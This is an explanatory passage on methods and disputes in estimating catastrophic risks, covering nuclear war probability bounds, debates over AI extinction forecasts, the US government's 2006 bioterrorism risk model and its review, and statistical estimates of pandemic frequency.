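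Baum and colleagues list 59 incidents that went part of the way to nuclear war. These are harder to classify than a mechanical failure such as a burst tyre, because historians disagree about how close they came to war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo readied before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the torpedo would be used, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. Baum and colleagues point to other accounts, in which the submarine never came close to firing. They do not estimate the probability of nuclear war, because doing so would take "considerable guesswork".

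Hellman also mentions that one could avoid Podvig's objection by estimating only how often major crises occur, since at least one has happened. But this leaves out the probability that a crisis leads to war, which is what people most want to know.

### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

Brookings accepts that Bayesian reasoning can help one person adjust a belief, but sees no way to decide between two people's beliefs. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, cites two more of Kennedy's advisers whose recollections differed. Douglas Dillon recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered thinking he might not survive the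 week.

None of these men knew about the torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had in Cuba to repel an invasion. Both came to light later, and someone who started from Bundy's figure should raise it on learning of them, although the evidence doesn't determine by how much.

The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about which estimate was right. The chance of avoiding war was 99 percent if Bundy was right and 58 percent if the middle of Kennedy's range was right. The outcome therefore favours Bundy's estimate by a factor of only 1.7, although the two estimates of the chance of war differ by a factor of about 40.

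Modellers who need one number have to combine such estimates. Baum (2018) reports in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that Lundgren used Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates to put the chance of nuclear war from the Cuban missile crisis at 21.3 percent. That is the arithmetic mean of Bundy's figure and the midpoint of Kennedy's range. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, would have been 6.5 percent. No fact about the crisis favours one kind of average over the other, so Brookings is right on this point.

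### How far can bounds go?

In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), an exchange with Vinton Cerf, Hellman argues that people can agree on upper and lower limits on the risk of nuclear war without agreeing on a number. A risk of 1 percent per day is plainly too high, because it would mean a 97 percent chance of nuclear war within a year (1 − 0.99^365). One in a million per year is too low, in his view, because deterrence as currently practised would then last about a million years.

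He then narrows the range, assuming that the risk is constant from year to year. At 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for sixty years would be less than one in 500. At 0.1 percent a year, current policies could continue for about a thousand years, long enough for about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in war. That leaves 1 percent a year as the nearest order of magnitude, with a range of about 0.3 to 3 percent. Over an 85-year life, 1 percent a year gives a 57 percent chance of nuclear war.

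Hellman's upper limit follows from the record of years without nuclear war, unless the world has been extraordinarily lucky, a possibility he leaves to later studies. The record can't establish his lower limit, because it is about as likely under one small yearly risk as under another. That limit depends on how likely a crisis is to lead to war. With one major crisis in 66 years, the midpoint of Kennedy's range implies a yearly risk of about 0.6 percent from such crises, well within Hellman's range. Bundy's figure implies 0.015 percent, well below Hellman's lower limit, although false alarms and other routes to war would add to the risk.

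The bounding argument refutes the claim that nothing can be known, but the case for its lower limit reopens the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy. Hellman reports that when he informally polled about a thousand people, the vast majority thought 10 percent was too high and 0.1 percent too low. This shows that his limits are persuasive, but most people judge how dangerous a crisis is from the same few stories.

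### Bent numbers and hidden restraint

In a discussion with Hellman about a National Academies study of whether to quantify the risk of nuclear war, Cerf agreed that the risk is unacceptable. But he thinks numbers do more harm than good, because many people find mathematical arguments confusing and others can twist an estimate to support whatever conclusion they want. He prefers Hellman's analogy of a man in a vest packed with explosives who sits down beside you and explains that he is not a suicide bomber, because the buttons that detonate the vest are in Washington and Moscow. You would still get away from him as fast as you could.

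Brookings suspects that some of the headline estimates of nuclear war risk in 2022 were meant to create urgency, and mocks one of them, 16.8 percent, as overly precise. That figure matches the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation of 30% × 80% × 70%, reproduced in NV's *Swedish scientist estimates probability of global nuclear war at 17%*. Lowering each of his three guesses by ten percentage points gives 8 percent, and raising each by ten gives 29 percent, so the decimal place in 16.8 is meaningless. But readers can discover this only because Tegmark published his inputs, and they could not run the same check on a verbal estimate such as "a serious risk".

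Hellman replies to Cerf along these lines. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, said that America would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara said that human fallibility and nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". It is hard to tell who is right while both speak in generalities. To put numbers on the dispute, each side would have to state how large it thinks the risk is and how much risk it would accept. The vest analogy has another weakness. A person can run away from the vest without giving anything up, whereas Schlesinger thought that abandoning deterrence would do serious harm.

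Brookings also describes a bias that could affect even an honest forecaster. Russia's leaders gain bargaining power by making nuclear threats in public, while efforts to avoid war often happen in private. If outsiders raise their estimates of the risk of war after each threat and never see the restraint, those estimates will keep rising even if the threats only repeat one another.

This can happen, but it comes from bad updating. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a leader intends to use a nuclear weapon at 2 percent, and thinks such a leader is one and a half times as likely as a bluffer to make a public threat. One threat raises the estimate to 3 percent. Treating five threats as independent evidence raises it to 13 percent. If the last four only repeat the first, and a bluffer would have repeated it just as readily, the estimate should stay at 3 percent. Counting the repeats as independent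 evidence is the same mistake as assuming that two safeguards with a shared power supply fail independently.

Hidden information can also point to greater danger. Stein writes that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon, and that the CIA put the chance of Russian use at 50 percent. Facts that came out after the Cuban missile crisis made it look more dangerous than most participants had thought.

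### Pathways without probabilities

Brookings proposes a "possibilistic" approach instead. Analysts accept that nuclear war is possible and that nobody can determine its likelihood, then identify the pathways that lead to it and how to close them. For Ukraine, this meant reducing what Vladimir Putin might hope to gain from a limited nuclear strike. NATO would assure him that it did not seek to overthrow his regime, and hint that this could change if he used nuclear weapons.

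Podvig (2022), in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, reasons in a similar way. He lists steps that Russia would have to take first, such as changing its rhetoric and removing warheads from storage, and suggests ways to make the later steps harder. The article is useful even though it gives no numerical probabilities. However, much of its reassurance depends on Podvig's claim that there is "a good chance" that outsiders would detect warheads on the move.

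Stein says that nobody can estimate likelihoods, but she implicitly does so when she assesses several scenarios. She finds "no compelling logic" behind one and calls a step in another "hard to imagine". She also concludes that escalation by miscalculation was not a grave concern in the weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, which implies that its probability was low. Fortune (2022) reports experts who called the odds impossible to calculate, then describes the likelihood as small so long as Western countries stay out of direct combat. Brookings allows relative claims, such as "more than yesterday", and recommends working on "the most salient" pathways. But salience is a poor substitute for likelihood, since Brookings says it may explain why the estimates of 2022 differed so much.

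Whether this matters depends on the decision. A telephone call between military chiefs probably makes one pathway less likely without making another more likely, so nobody needs a number to recommend it. Keeping missiles on high alert is different. Baum writes the yearly rate of nuclear war as

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the rate of events that could provoke a deliberate first strike and λ_F is the rate of false beliefs that an attack is under way. Each P is the chance that such an event leads to a launch. High alert may shrink the first product by strengthening deterrence, and enlarge the second by making a mistaken launch easier. A list of pathways contains both products, but it cannot show which change is larger.

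Baum makes the same point about disarmament, since nuclear weapons may make major wars less frequent but more severe. Choosing a policy means comparing the two effects, whether or not anyone writes the comparison down. The comparison can be rough. To choose an alert level, a government needs to know which product would change more, and it can know that while remaining very unsure of the total.

### The same dispute over AI

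Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor applied these objections to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities, but object that governments may restrict people's freedom based on estimates that nobody can justify to a sceptic.

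Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles such an extinction. The second is to combine data with theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 0.38 percent, and months of argument changed few minds.

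They also doubt that forecasters' track records on other questions could show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would get the better score under a common scoring rule. They conclude that exaggerating rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

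That goes too far. The test takes so long because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. Suppose the second forecaster gave 1 percent to 300 independent events that were really one-in-a-million chances. Probably none would happen, and if 1 percent were correct, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The real difficulty is finding 300 rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe, which is again the problem of missing past cases.

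The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. This would be a fair answer to Podvig, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept subjective probabilities and ask why a government should act on these particular estimates.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer than numbers. Her example is a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of an attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000,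 ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more concerned".

She also cites the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 percent in December 2021 to 70 percent two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This is one success, and invasions have many precedents.

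Narayanan and Kapoor's advice faces the same difficulty as Stein's. They want policies that help across a range of risk estimates, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks "what range?" and "by how much?" Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also argued that a policy that helps when the risk is negligible should have to help when it is high.

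The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to limit people's freedom, while Hellman places it on those who want to keep running a risk. He asks whether we can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose chance of failure is unknown. Better estimates would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what to do without them.

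In a longer 2025 essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the pair write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities" but aim to describe "the median outcome". A median is itself a claim about probability, since it puts half the chances on each side. It doesn't describe the extremes, so someone could accept their median and still see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Their main recommendation is resilience. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, quotes their definition of it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Like the telephone call between generals, many such measures are worth having at almost any level of risk, but harder choices, such as whether to delay a powerful system, depend more on how large the risk is.

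In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about the labour market in 2035, but says AI "might" transform human life more than any earlier technology. This is also possibilistic reasoning, and here it increases the alarm. The critic also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. In 2024 they had dismissed the industrial revolution as a guide to the risk of losing control of AI.

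### What AI modellers cannot count

Wide disagreement among experts does not by itself make the probability of an AI catastrophe harder to quantify than that of nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, a factor of 48. The range in Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken nuclear launches is even wider, although the two ranges measure different things. The model's range also depends heavily on prior opinion about what leaders would do.

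Nuclear modellers have more evidence than AI modellers about events lower down the fault tree. They know the chain from sensor to president, and they have seven years of alarm counts and dozens of incidents to interpret. They also have Hellman's upper limit on the risk, which rests on sixty years without a nuclear war. By comparison, if AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe had existed for three years, a risk of 10 percent a year would still leave a 73 percent chance that no catastrophe had occurred.

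AI also lacks a natural baseline for what people are assumed to be doing about the danger, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay. An estimate is useful for policy only if that assumption is clear. For asteroids, the natural assumption is that nobody deflects them, and Hellman assumes deterrence as currently practised. AI has no equivalent because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them, and nobody can say how much of that work a forecast of catastrophe should assume.

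Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because milestones are reached or missed often enough to show who forecasts them well. Hickman would use the same track record to decide whose model of AI to trust. But it is hard to choose milestones that matter. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

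## What did reviewers find wrong with the US government's bioterrorism risk model?

The US government has also estimated the probability of bioterrorist attacks, which have few precedents. In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, to guide spending on research and preparedness. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered three methods and chose PRA. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the method. In 2008 the Council's committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

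### Seventeen stages for each agent

The assessment covers 28 biological agents, 27 natural and one engineered. Battelle analysed each with an event tree of 17 stages, using reactor safety studies as its starting point. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes a tree that begins with how often terrorists attempt an attack, continues through their choice of target and agent, and ends with whether the authorities detect the release. At five stages the authorities could stop or detect the attack, and the other twelve are the terrorists' choices. The model treats all seventeen as chance events, and each complete path through them is a scenario.

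The full tree has about a billion possible paths. Battelle made it manageable by running each agent separately and ending a path early if, for example, the authorities intercepted the plot. That left between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios per agent. A single agent's tree could still require more than 5,000 different probabilities.

Experts, most of them Battelle's own, supplied these probabilities as ranges. For each agent, a computer drew 500 complete sets of probabilities and combined them with separate estimates of how many people would die. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion, even assuming the terrorists had chosen that agent, but might kill tens of thousands of people. The main output was a chart ranking the agents by expected deaths, with a range for each. Battelle normalised the results by dividing them by the total for the 28 agents, so the chart showed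 each agent's share of the risk, not a number of deaths.

### The mathematical errors

The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), which relied only on briefings, found the work mostly "consistent with well-accepted practice" in fields such as reactor safety. The council's final review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that "have corrupted results". DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of that review and accepted that only one of the alleged errors was real.

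It concerns how many attacks a group carries out before the authorities stop it. If each further attack succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

Battelle's report instead gave 1 + s/(1 + s)², and a later briefing gave 1 + s/(1 − s)². If s is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but these formulas give 1.25 and 91. The model multiplies deaths by the formula's result, so the committee warned that the results could be wrong by a factor of ten.

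In documents attached to its reply, DHS (2008) said that the first formula was a typing error that never entered the calculations. The second formula was used, but the average value of s in the model was 0.56 for attacks prepared abroad and 0.64 for those prepared in the United States. At those values, the formula overstates the number of attacks by factors of 1.7 and 2.1. DHS added that the error affected all agents equally, so it cancelled out when Battelle divided by the total.

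This is a good defence of the ranking. Even if some agents had a larger share of foreign plots than others, the comparison between any two would shift by about a quarter at most, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But the defence works only because the assessment reported no absolute numbers, and the committee also objected to that omission.

The committee also thought Battelle had mishandled choices with several branches, whose probabilities must add up to 1. DHS replied that the software turned each of them into a series of two-way choices, which guarantees the right total. The committee also questioned how Battelle drew the 500 samples. DHS conceded that it had not checked whether 500 were enough to make the method more efficient than simple random draws, but pointed out that using too few would not bias the estimates.

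A more basic problem is that the multiple-attack formula treats each attack as no harder than the last. The committee expected any detected attack to change every probability in the tree, just as American security measures changed after 11 September 2001. Battelle would then have to re-estimate the main inputs.

### Shares of an unknown total

The committee pointed out that if the United States developed cheap detectors and better quarantine procedures that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, the normalised results would not change. The ranking could therefore help officials decide which agent to work on first, but not whether a defence against all of them was worth its cost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, similarly complained that the assessment did not indicate how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

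According to DHS, its customers wanted relative risk. White House and department officials had told the committee so, and removing the normalisation would take only the "push of a button". One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had helped Battelle design a better relative measure for the next assessment. Ezell and colleagues also argue that shares are practical, because intelligence experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to give a probability for either. But removing the normalisation would have produced absolute figures that included the inflated number of attacks.

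The committee also complained that the method was far more detailed than the data could support. Its main example was a model of how contagious diseases spread. Some committee members repeated the point in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), arguing that so much detail gave an illusion of precision. DHS replied that the committee had examined the wrong model, one that Battelle was considering for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. DHS also found that parts of the draft closely matched an email from Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, who was not a committee member, had attended part of one briefing and had "only an hour's exposure to the work". If DHS was right, the criticism was useful advice for the next assessment but weak grounds for rejecting the 2006 one.

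The committee and DHS also disagreed about whether experts should give a range for each probability. The overall chance of following a branch depends only on the average of its range, so the committee recommended asking for single probabilities. DHS accepted the mathematics, but argued that without ranges its leaders would have treated the ranking as firm from first place to last. The ranges had let it group the agents into tiers whose risks could be told apart. DHS has the better argument on this point, because averages alone cannot show whether the risks of the agents in first and fifth place really differ.

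DHS had a weaker answer to the criticism that the assessment was of little use for managing risk. Officials could not easily test how spending on a vaccine or a detector would change the results, because every change had to go through an analyst and took a long time. DHS objected that more than a third of the committee's 13 recommendations concerned the assessment's scope, which the White House had set, rather than its method. But the president had asked in his directive for assessments that would guide investment, so it was fair to ask whether this one could do that.

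### When the attacker adapts

The committee's most important criticism was that the tree treats terrorists' decisions as chance events. Unlike a reactor valve, a terrorist may choose to act when it would do the most harm. In the 2006 assessment, experts set the probability of each choice in advance. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the estimated deaths would rise, but the estimated chance of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same. The committee argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of an adversary's choice instead of taking it as an input.

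Parnell and colleagues illustrate the criticism with the attacks of 11 September. Experts would have given al-Qaeda a small probability of choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon, and multiplying that by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it looks, because almost any plot is improbable when described in enough detail, and an event tree adds up the risks from thousands of plots. The main problem is that al-Qaeda chose its plot for the damage it would do, so the probability of the attack depended on how many people it would kill.

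An invented example shows how this can mislead a defender. A city expects one attack, which would kill 100 people at its stadium or 80 at its railway station. Experts give the stadium a 60 percent chance of being the target. The city can afford to cut deaths by 90 percent at one site or by half at both.

| Defence | Deaths if the stadium is attacked | Deaths if the station is attacked | Expected deaths with fixed 60/40 odds | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse target |
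|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 92 | 100 |
| Stadium only | 10 | 80 | 38 | 80 |
| Station only | 100 | 8 | 63 | 100 |
| Both, at half strength | 50 | 40 | 46 | 50 |

With fixed odds, protecting the stadium appears to save 54 lives and is the best choice. But if the attacker notices the new guards and goes to the station, 80 people die. If he would otherwise have struck the undefended stadium, the protection saves only 20 lives, while dividing the money would have saved 50. The fixed odds overstate the benefit of guarding one site and lead the city to the wrong decision.

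### Models in which both sides choose

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several ways to include such reactions. The simplest is red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to get past the defences. It is cheap and reveals weaknesses that planners have overlooked, but it does not show how to divide a budget.

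Gregory Parnell, the committee's chair, proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree. In his version, terrorists facing a choice always take the branch with the greatest expected damage. The authorities' actions remain chance events because the terrorists cannot be sure of them. His version also drops the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, and uses a single probability for each remaining chance event.

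Gerald Brown, another committee member, and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School proposed a model in three steps. The defender first chooses a set of investments d. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack a that will do most damage. The defender then limits the harm with whatever it has already bought, such as a stock of vaccine. If D(d, a) is the damage before this response and M(d, a) is the most that the response can prevent, the defender looks for

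the d that minimises the largest value, over all a, of D(d, a) − M(d, a)

The last column of the table shows the results of this calculation with no response, and its lowest figure is 50, for the divided defence. Military planners had used similar models to choose their own attacks, and after 2001 Brown's group reversed them to protect American infrastructure. The committee also described a game-theory model in which the damage from each pair of choices is uncertain, but it did not think any of these models would be enough by itself.

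A related approach, adversarial risk analysis, keeps probabilities for the attacker's choices but derives them from a model of how the attacker decides. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and information, then works out what the attacker would do in each case. Suppose the city thinks there is a chance q that the attacker will study its defences and pick whichever target would lead to more expected deaths, and that otherwise the city keeps the 60/40 odds. Guarding only the stadium then leads to 38 + 42q expected deaths, and dividing the money leads to 46 + 4q. Dividing the money is better whenever q is above 21 percent, so the city only needs to know whether q is above that threshold.

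### The department's defence

DHS rejected the claim that it had ignored the terrorists' intelligence. It said that when intelligence analysts estimated the probability of each choice, they had already considered the terrorists' goals and the damage they expected to cause. At a meeting in February 2007, Pollock had agreed that an analyst could account for all this in a single probability.

DHS also criticized the alternatives, Parnell's and Brown's models, which both assume that terrorists know which early decisions will eventually do the most harm. DHS doubted this, since even the government, after years of work, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody has the data for that. This objection is serious because a defender who assumes a perfectly informed attacker may spend heavily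 to stop attacks that no real group would attempt. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that even the existing assessment put too much emphasis on severe scenarios and too little on what terrorists were known to want and be able to do. Models that always select the most damaging attack would emphasize severe scenarios even more.

DHS also pointed to a second ranking of the agents, made with a simpler method that scores them on several criteria. This confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities from the event trees, but the committee had barely mentioned it. However, the agreement is only weak support for the priorities if both methods relied on the same experts or left out the same reactions by terrorists.

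To show that the committee's view of PRA was not generally accepted, DHS asked Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell to poll seven prominent risk analysts. Five of them, including John Garrick and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about relying on PRA alone but wanted to supplement it rather than replace it.

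The poll refutes the idea that specialists had rejected event trees for terrorism. It is much weaker evidence about the 2006 assessment. Von Winterfeldt and Ezell acknowledged that the seven respondents were not necessarily familiar with that assessment, so they had asked only about the methods in general. Although the draft called PRA, as DHS had used it, the wrong framework, the committee recommended exploring other models "in addition to using event trees", which was close to Bier and Haimes's position.

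DHS also wanted to know why the committee had turned so sharply against the assessment. The committee explained that it saw the full report only after finishing its interim report. DHS replied that its records showed copies going to Parnell and Brown in October 2006, months before the interim report came out. Whoever was right about the dates, the interim report had already recommended better modelling of intelligent adversaries, so that criticism did not depend on the full report. DHS added that the outside experts who checked the committee's draft could not compare it with the full report, because the full report was classified.

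### Ezell and Bennett against Brown and Cox

The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, with some of the same people on each side. Ezell and von Winterfeldt were joined by Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. They defended the formula

risk = P(attack) × P(success given an attack) × consequences

as "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. All probabilities depend on what we currently know, they argued, and those for terrorists are no different in principle from those for earthquakes. Analysts can start from today's defences and reassess the probabilities when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues added that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so decision makers should see the old estimate alongside the new one.

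They also argued that intelligence agencies would be vaguer without numbers. In 1951 American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

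Brown and Louis Anthony Cox replied with a series of counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, which the defender is probably ready for, and the bottom two, which look too hard. That leaves only the third attack, so the ranking becomes wrong once the attacker learns it. Another attacker might choose whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking correct.

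Those examples require the attacker to see the defender's results, which DHS kept secret, so Brown and Cox gave another in which the attacker only does some research. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from either plan to 200,000. If the attacker has to decide without knowing more, it will choose B, and defending only against B saves an average of 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, it will switch to A in the 40 percent of cases where B would fail. Defending against both plans then saves an average of 576,000 lives (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), so it becomes the better choice even though the defender has learned nothing new.

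Past attacks can be misleading for the same reason. In another example, elite teams succeed in 50 percent of type A attacks and 91 percent of type B attacks, while ordinary members succeed in 5 percent of A attacks and 10 percent of B attacks. Elite teams carried out most of the past A attacks and ordinary members nearly all the B attacks, so the overall success rate is 46 percent for A and 11 percent for B. This makes A look like the greater weakness, but if better defences against A push the attackers towards B, both groups will succeed about twice as often.

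Ezell and Andrew Collins objected that such toy examples did not show that the alternatives would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts cannot consider facts that only the terrorists have. Both replies are sound, but they do not settle the dispute. The examples disprove the claim that terrorists can be treated like earthquakes, but not that first-order indicators are useful. An indicator that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, and the examples do not show how often one leads to a bad decision.

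Ezell and colleagues agreed with the critics that probabilities have to change when defences do. In the stadium example, experts who reassessed the odds after the guards arrived would raise the probability of an attack on the station, and the error would shrink. But to choose between four options, the city would need four sets of odds before spending anything. For the 2006 assessment, experts would have had to reassess thousands of probabilities for every policy that officials wanted to compare. A model of the attacker's decision produces new odds automatically, although their accuracy depends on its assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows.

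### After 2008

DHS kept the assessment and revised it. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism*, it promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated. The 2008 edition already included wider economic, environmental and agricultural losses and the relative measure Pollock had helped design, and DHS planned further work on decision models from 2009. Parnell and colleagues said the 2008 changes would not alter the committee's findings about the method. Parnell and two co-authors later published their own bioterrorism model with an intelligent adversary, which is listed in GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*.

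The assessments had become routine by 2011, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described them in *National Preparedness*. DHS was producing terrorism risk assessments that compared chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, along with separate studies of individual threats. *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a government web page archived in December 2020, still listed DHS as the lead agency for the threat and risk assessments that help determine which medical countermeasures the country needs. Public documents don't make clear whether DHS still updates the bioterrorism assessment in 2026, or whether later versions model attackers who adapt to defences.

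## How do analysts estimate the chance that a pandemic begins?

A pandemic can begin without anyone intending it, so analysts can often leave out the adaptive attackers that complicated the bioterrorism assessment. Some analysts fit a curve to the record of past epidemics. Others model each step by which a virus passes from animals to people. For laboratory accidents, analysts multiply the rate at which workers become infected by the chance that an infected worker starts an epidemic.

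### Counting past epidemics

The simplest version of the first method uses the average rate of past pandemics, without fitting a curve. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* counted three influenza pandemics in a century and took that to mean one every 33 years. Three pandemics are too few for a precise estimate. If pandemics follow a Poisson process, that count is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 11 years to one every 160 years.

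When analysts average deaths instead of counting events, the result can depend on a single catastrophe. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, scaled to today's population. The 1918 influenza, which struck before doctors had antibiotics, raises that average almost tenfold, so starting the record a few years later would have removed most of the estimated risk.

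Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a much longer record. They collected 395 epidemics that began and ended between 1600 and 1945, and left out any that vaccines or effective treatments had stopped. For the 182 with a known death toll, they calculated an intensity i, the number of deaths per year for every thousand people then alive. The chance that an epidemic reaches at least intensity i is, on their fitted curve,

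H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−0.71)

where 0.38 is the share of epidemics intense enough for the curve to cover. The curve falls slowly. At high intensities, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times less likely. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7, which the formula gives to about one epidemic in 280.

To turn this into a yearly probability, analysts need the number of epidemics that begin each year. If n begin, the chance that at least one is this intense is 1 − (1 − H)^n. Marani and colleagues kept the curve fixed over four centuries but let n vary, because the number of epidemics per year had changed ninefold. Their results for an epidemic like that of 1918 depend heavily on which period n is taken from.

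| Assumed frequency of epidemics | Average wait | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| As around 1918 | 91 years | 1.1% |
| As in 2000–2019 | 400 years | 0.25% |
| Three times that of 2000–2019 | 127 years | 0.8% |
| Constant throughout, with a conventional curve | 235 years | 0.4% |

The 95 percent interval around the 400-year figure is 332 to 489 years, but it accounts only for errors in the historical death tolls. The choice of period affects the estimate much more, so a yearly rate may be unreliable for a changing danger such as AI.

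The tripled frequency comes from other research, which found that new diseases emerged more often between 1940 and 2000 as people altered the environment. Marani and colleagues' own record shows the opposite trend, with epidemics about four times as frequent around 1918 as in 2000–2019. Both trends could be real if doctors now stop more outbreaks while they are small, but then tripling the number of new diseases would not necessarily triple the number of epidemics.

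The paper is best known for estimating a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. For this figure, Marani and colleagues suppose that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other controls, as modelling had suggested for some countries. They calculate an average wait of 209 years for an epidemic that intense, which gives a 38 percent chance over the 100-year lifetime they assume (1 − (1 − 1/209)^100). At the intensity the world actually saw, the average wait is 59 years, which would give an 82 percent chance. Adjusting for controls makes COVID-19 more comparable with epidemics that ran their course in earlier centuries, but eight was the top of the range. If epidemics were three times as frequent, the 38 percent would become 76 percent.

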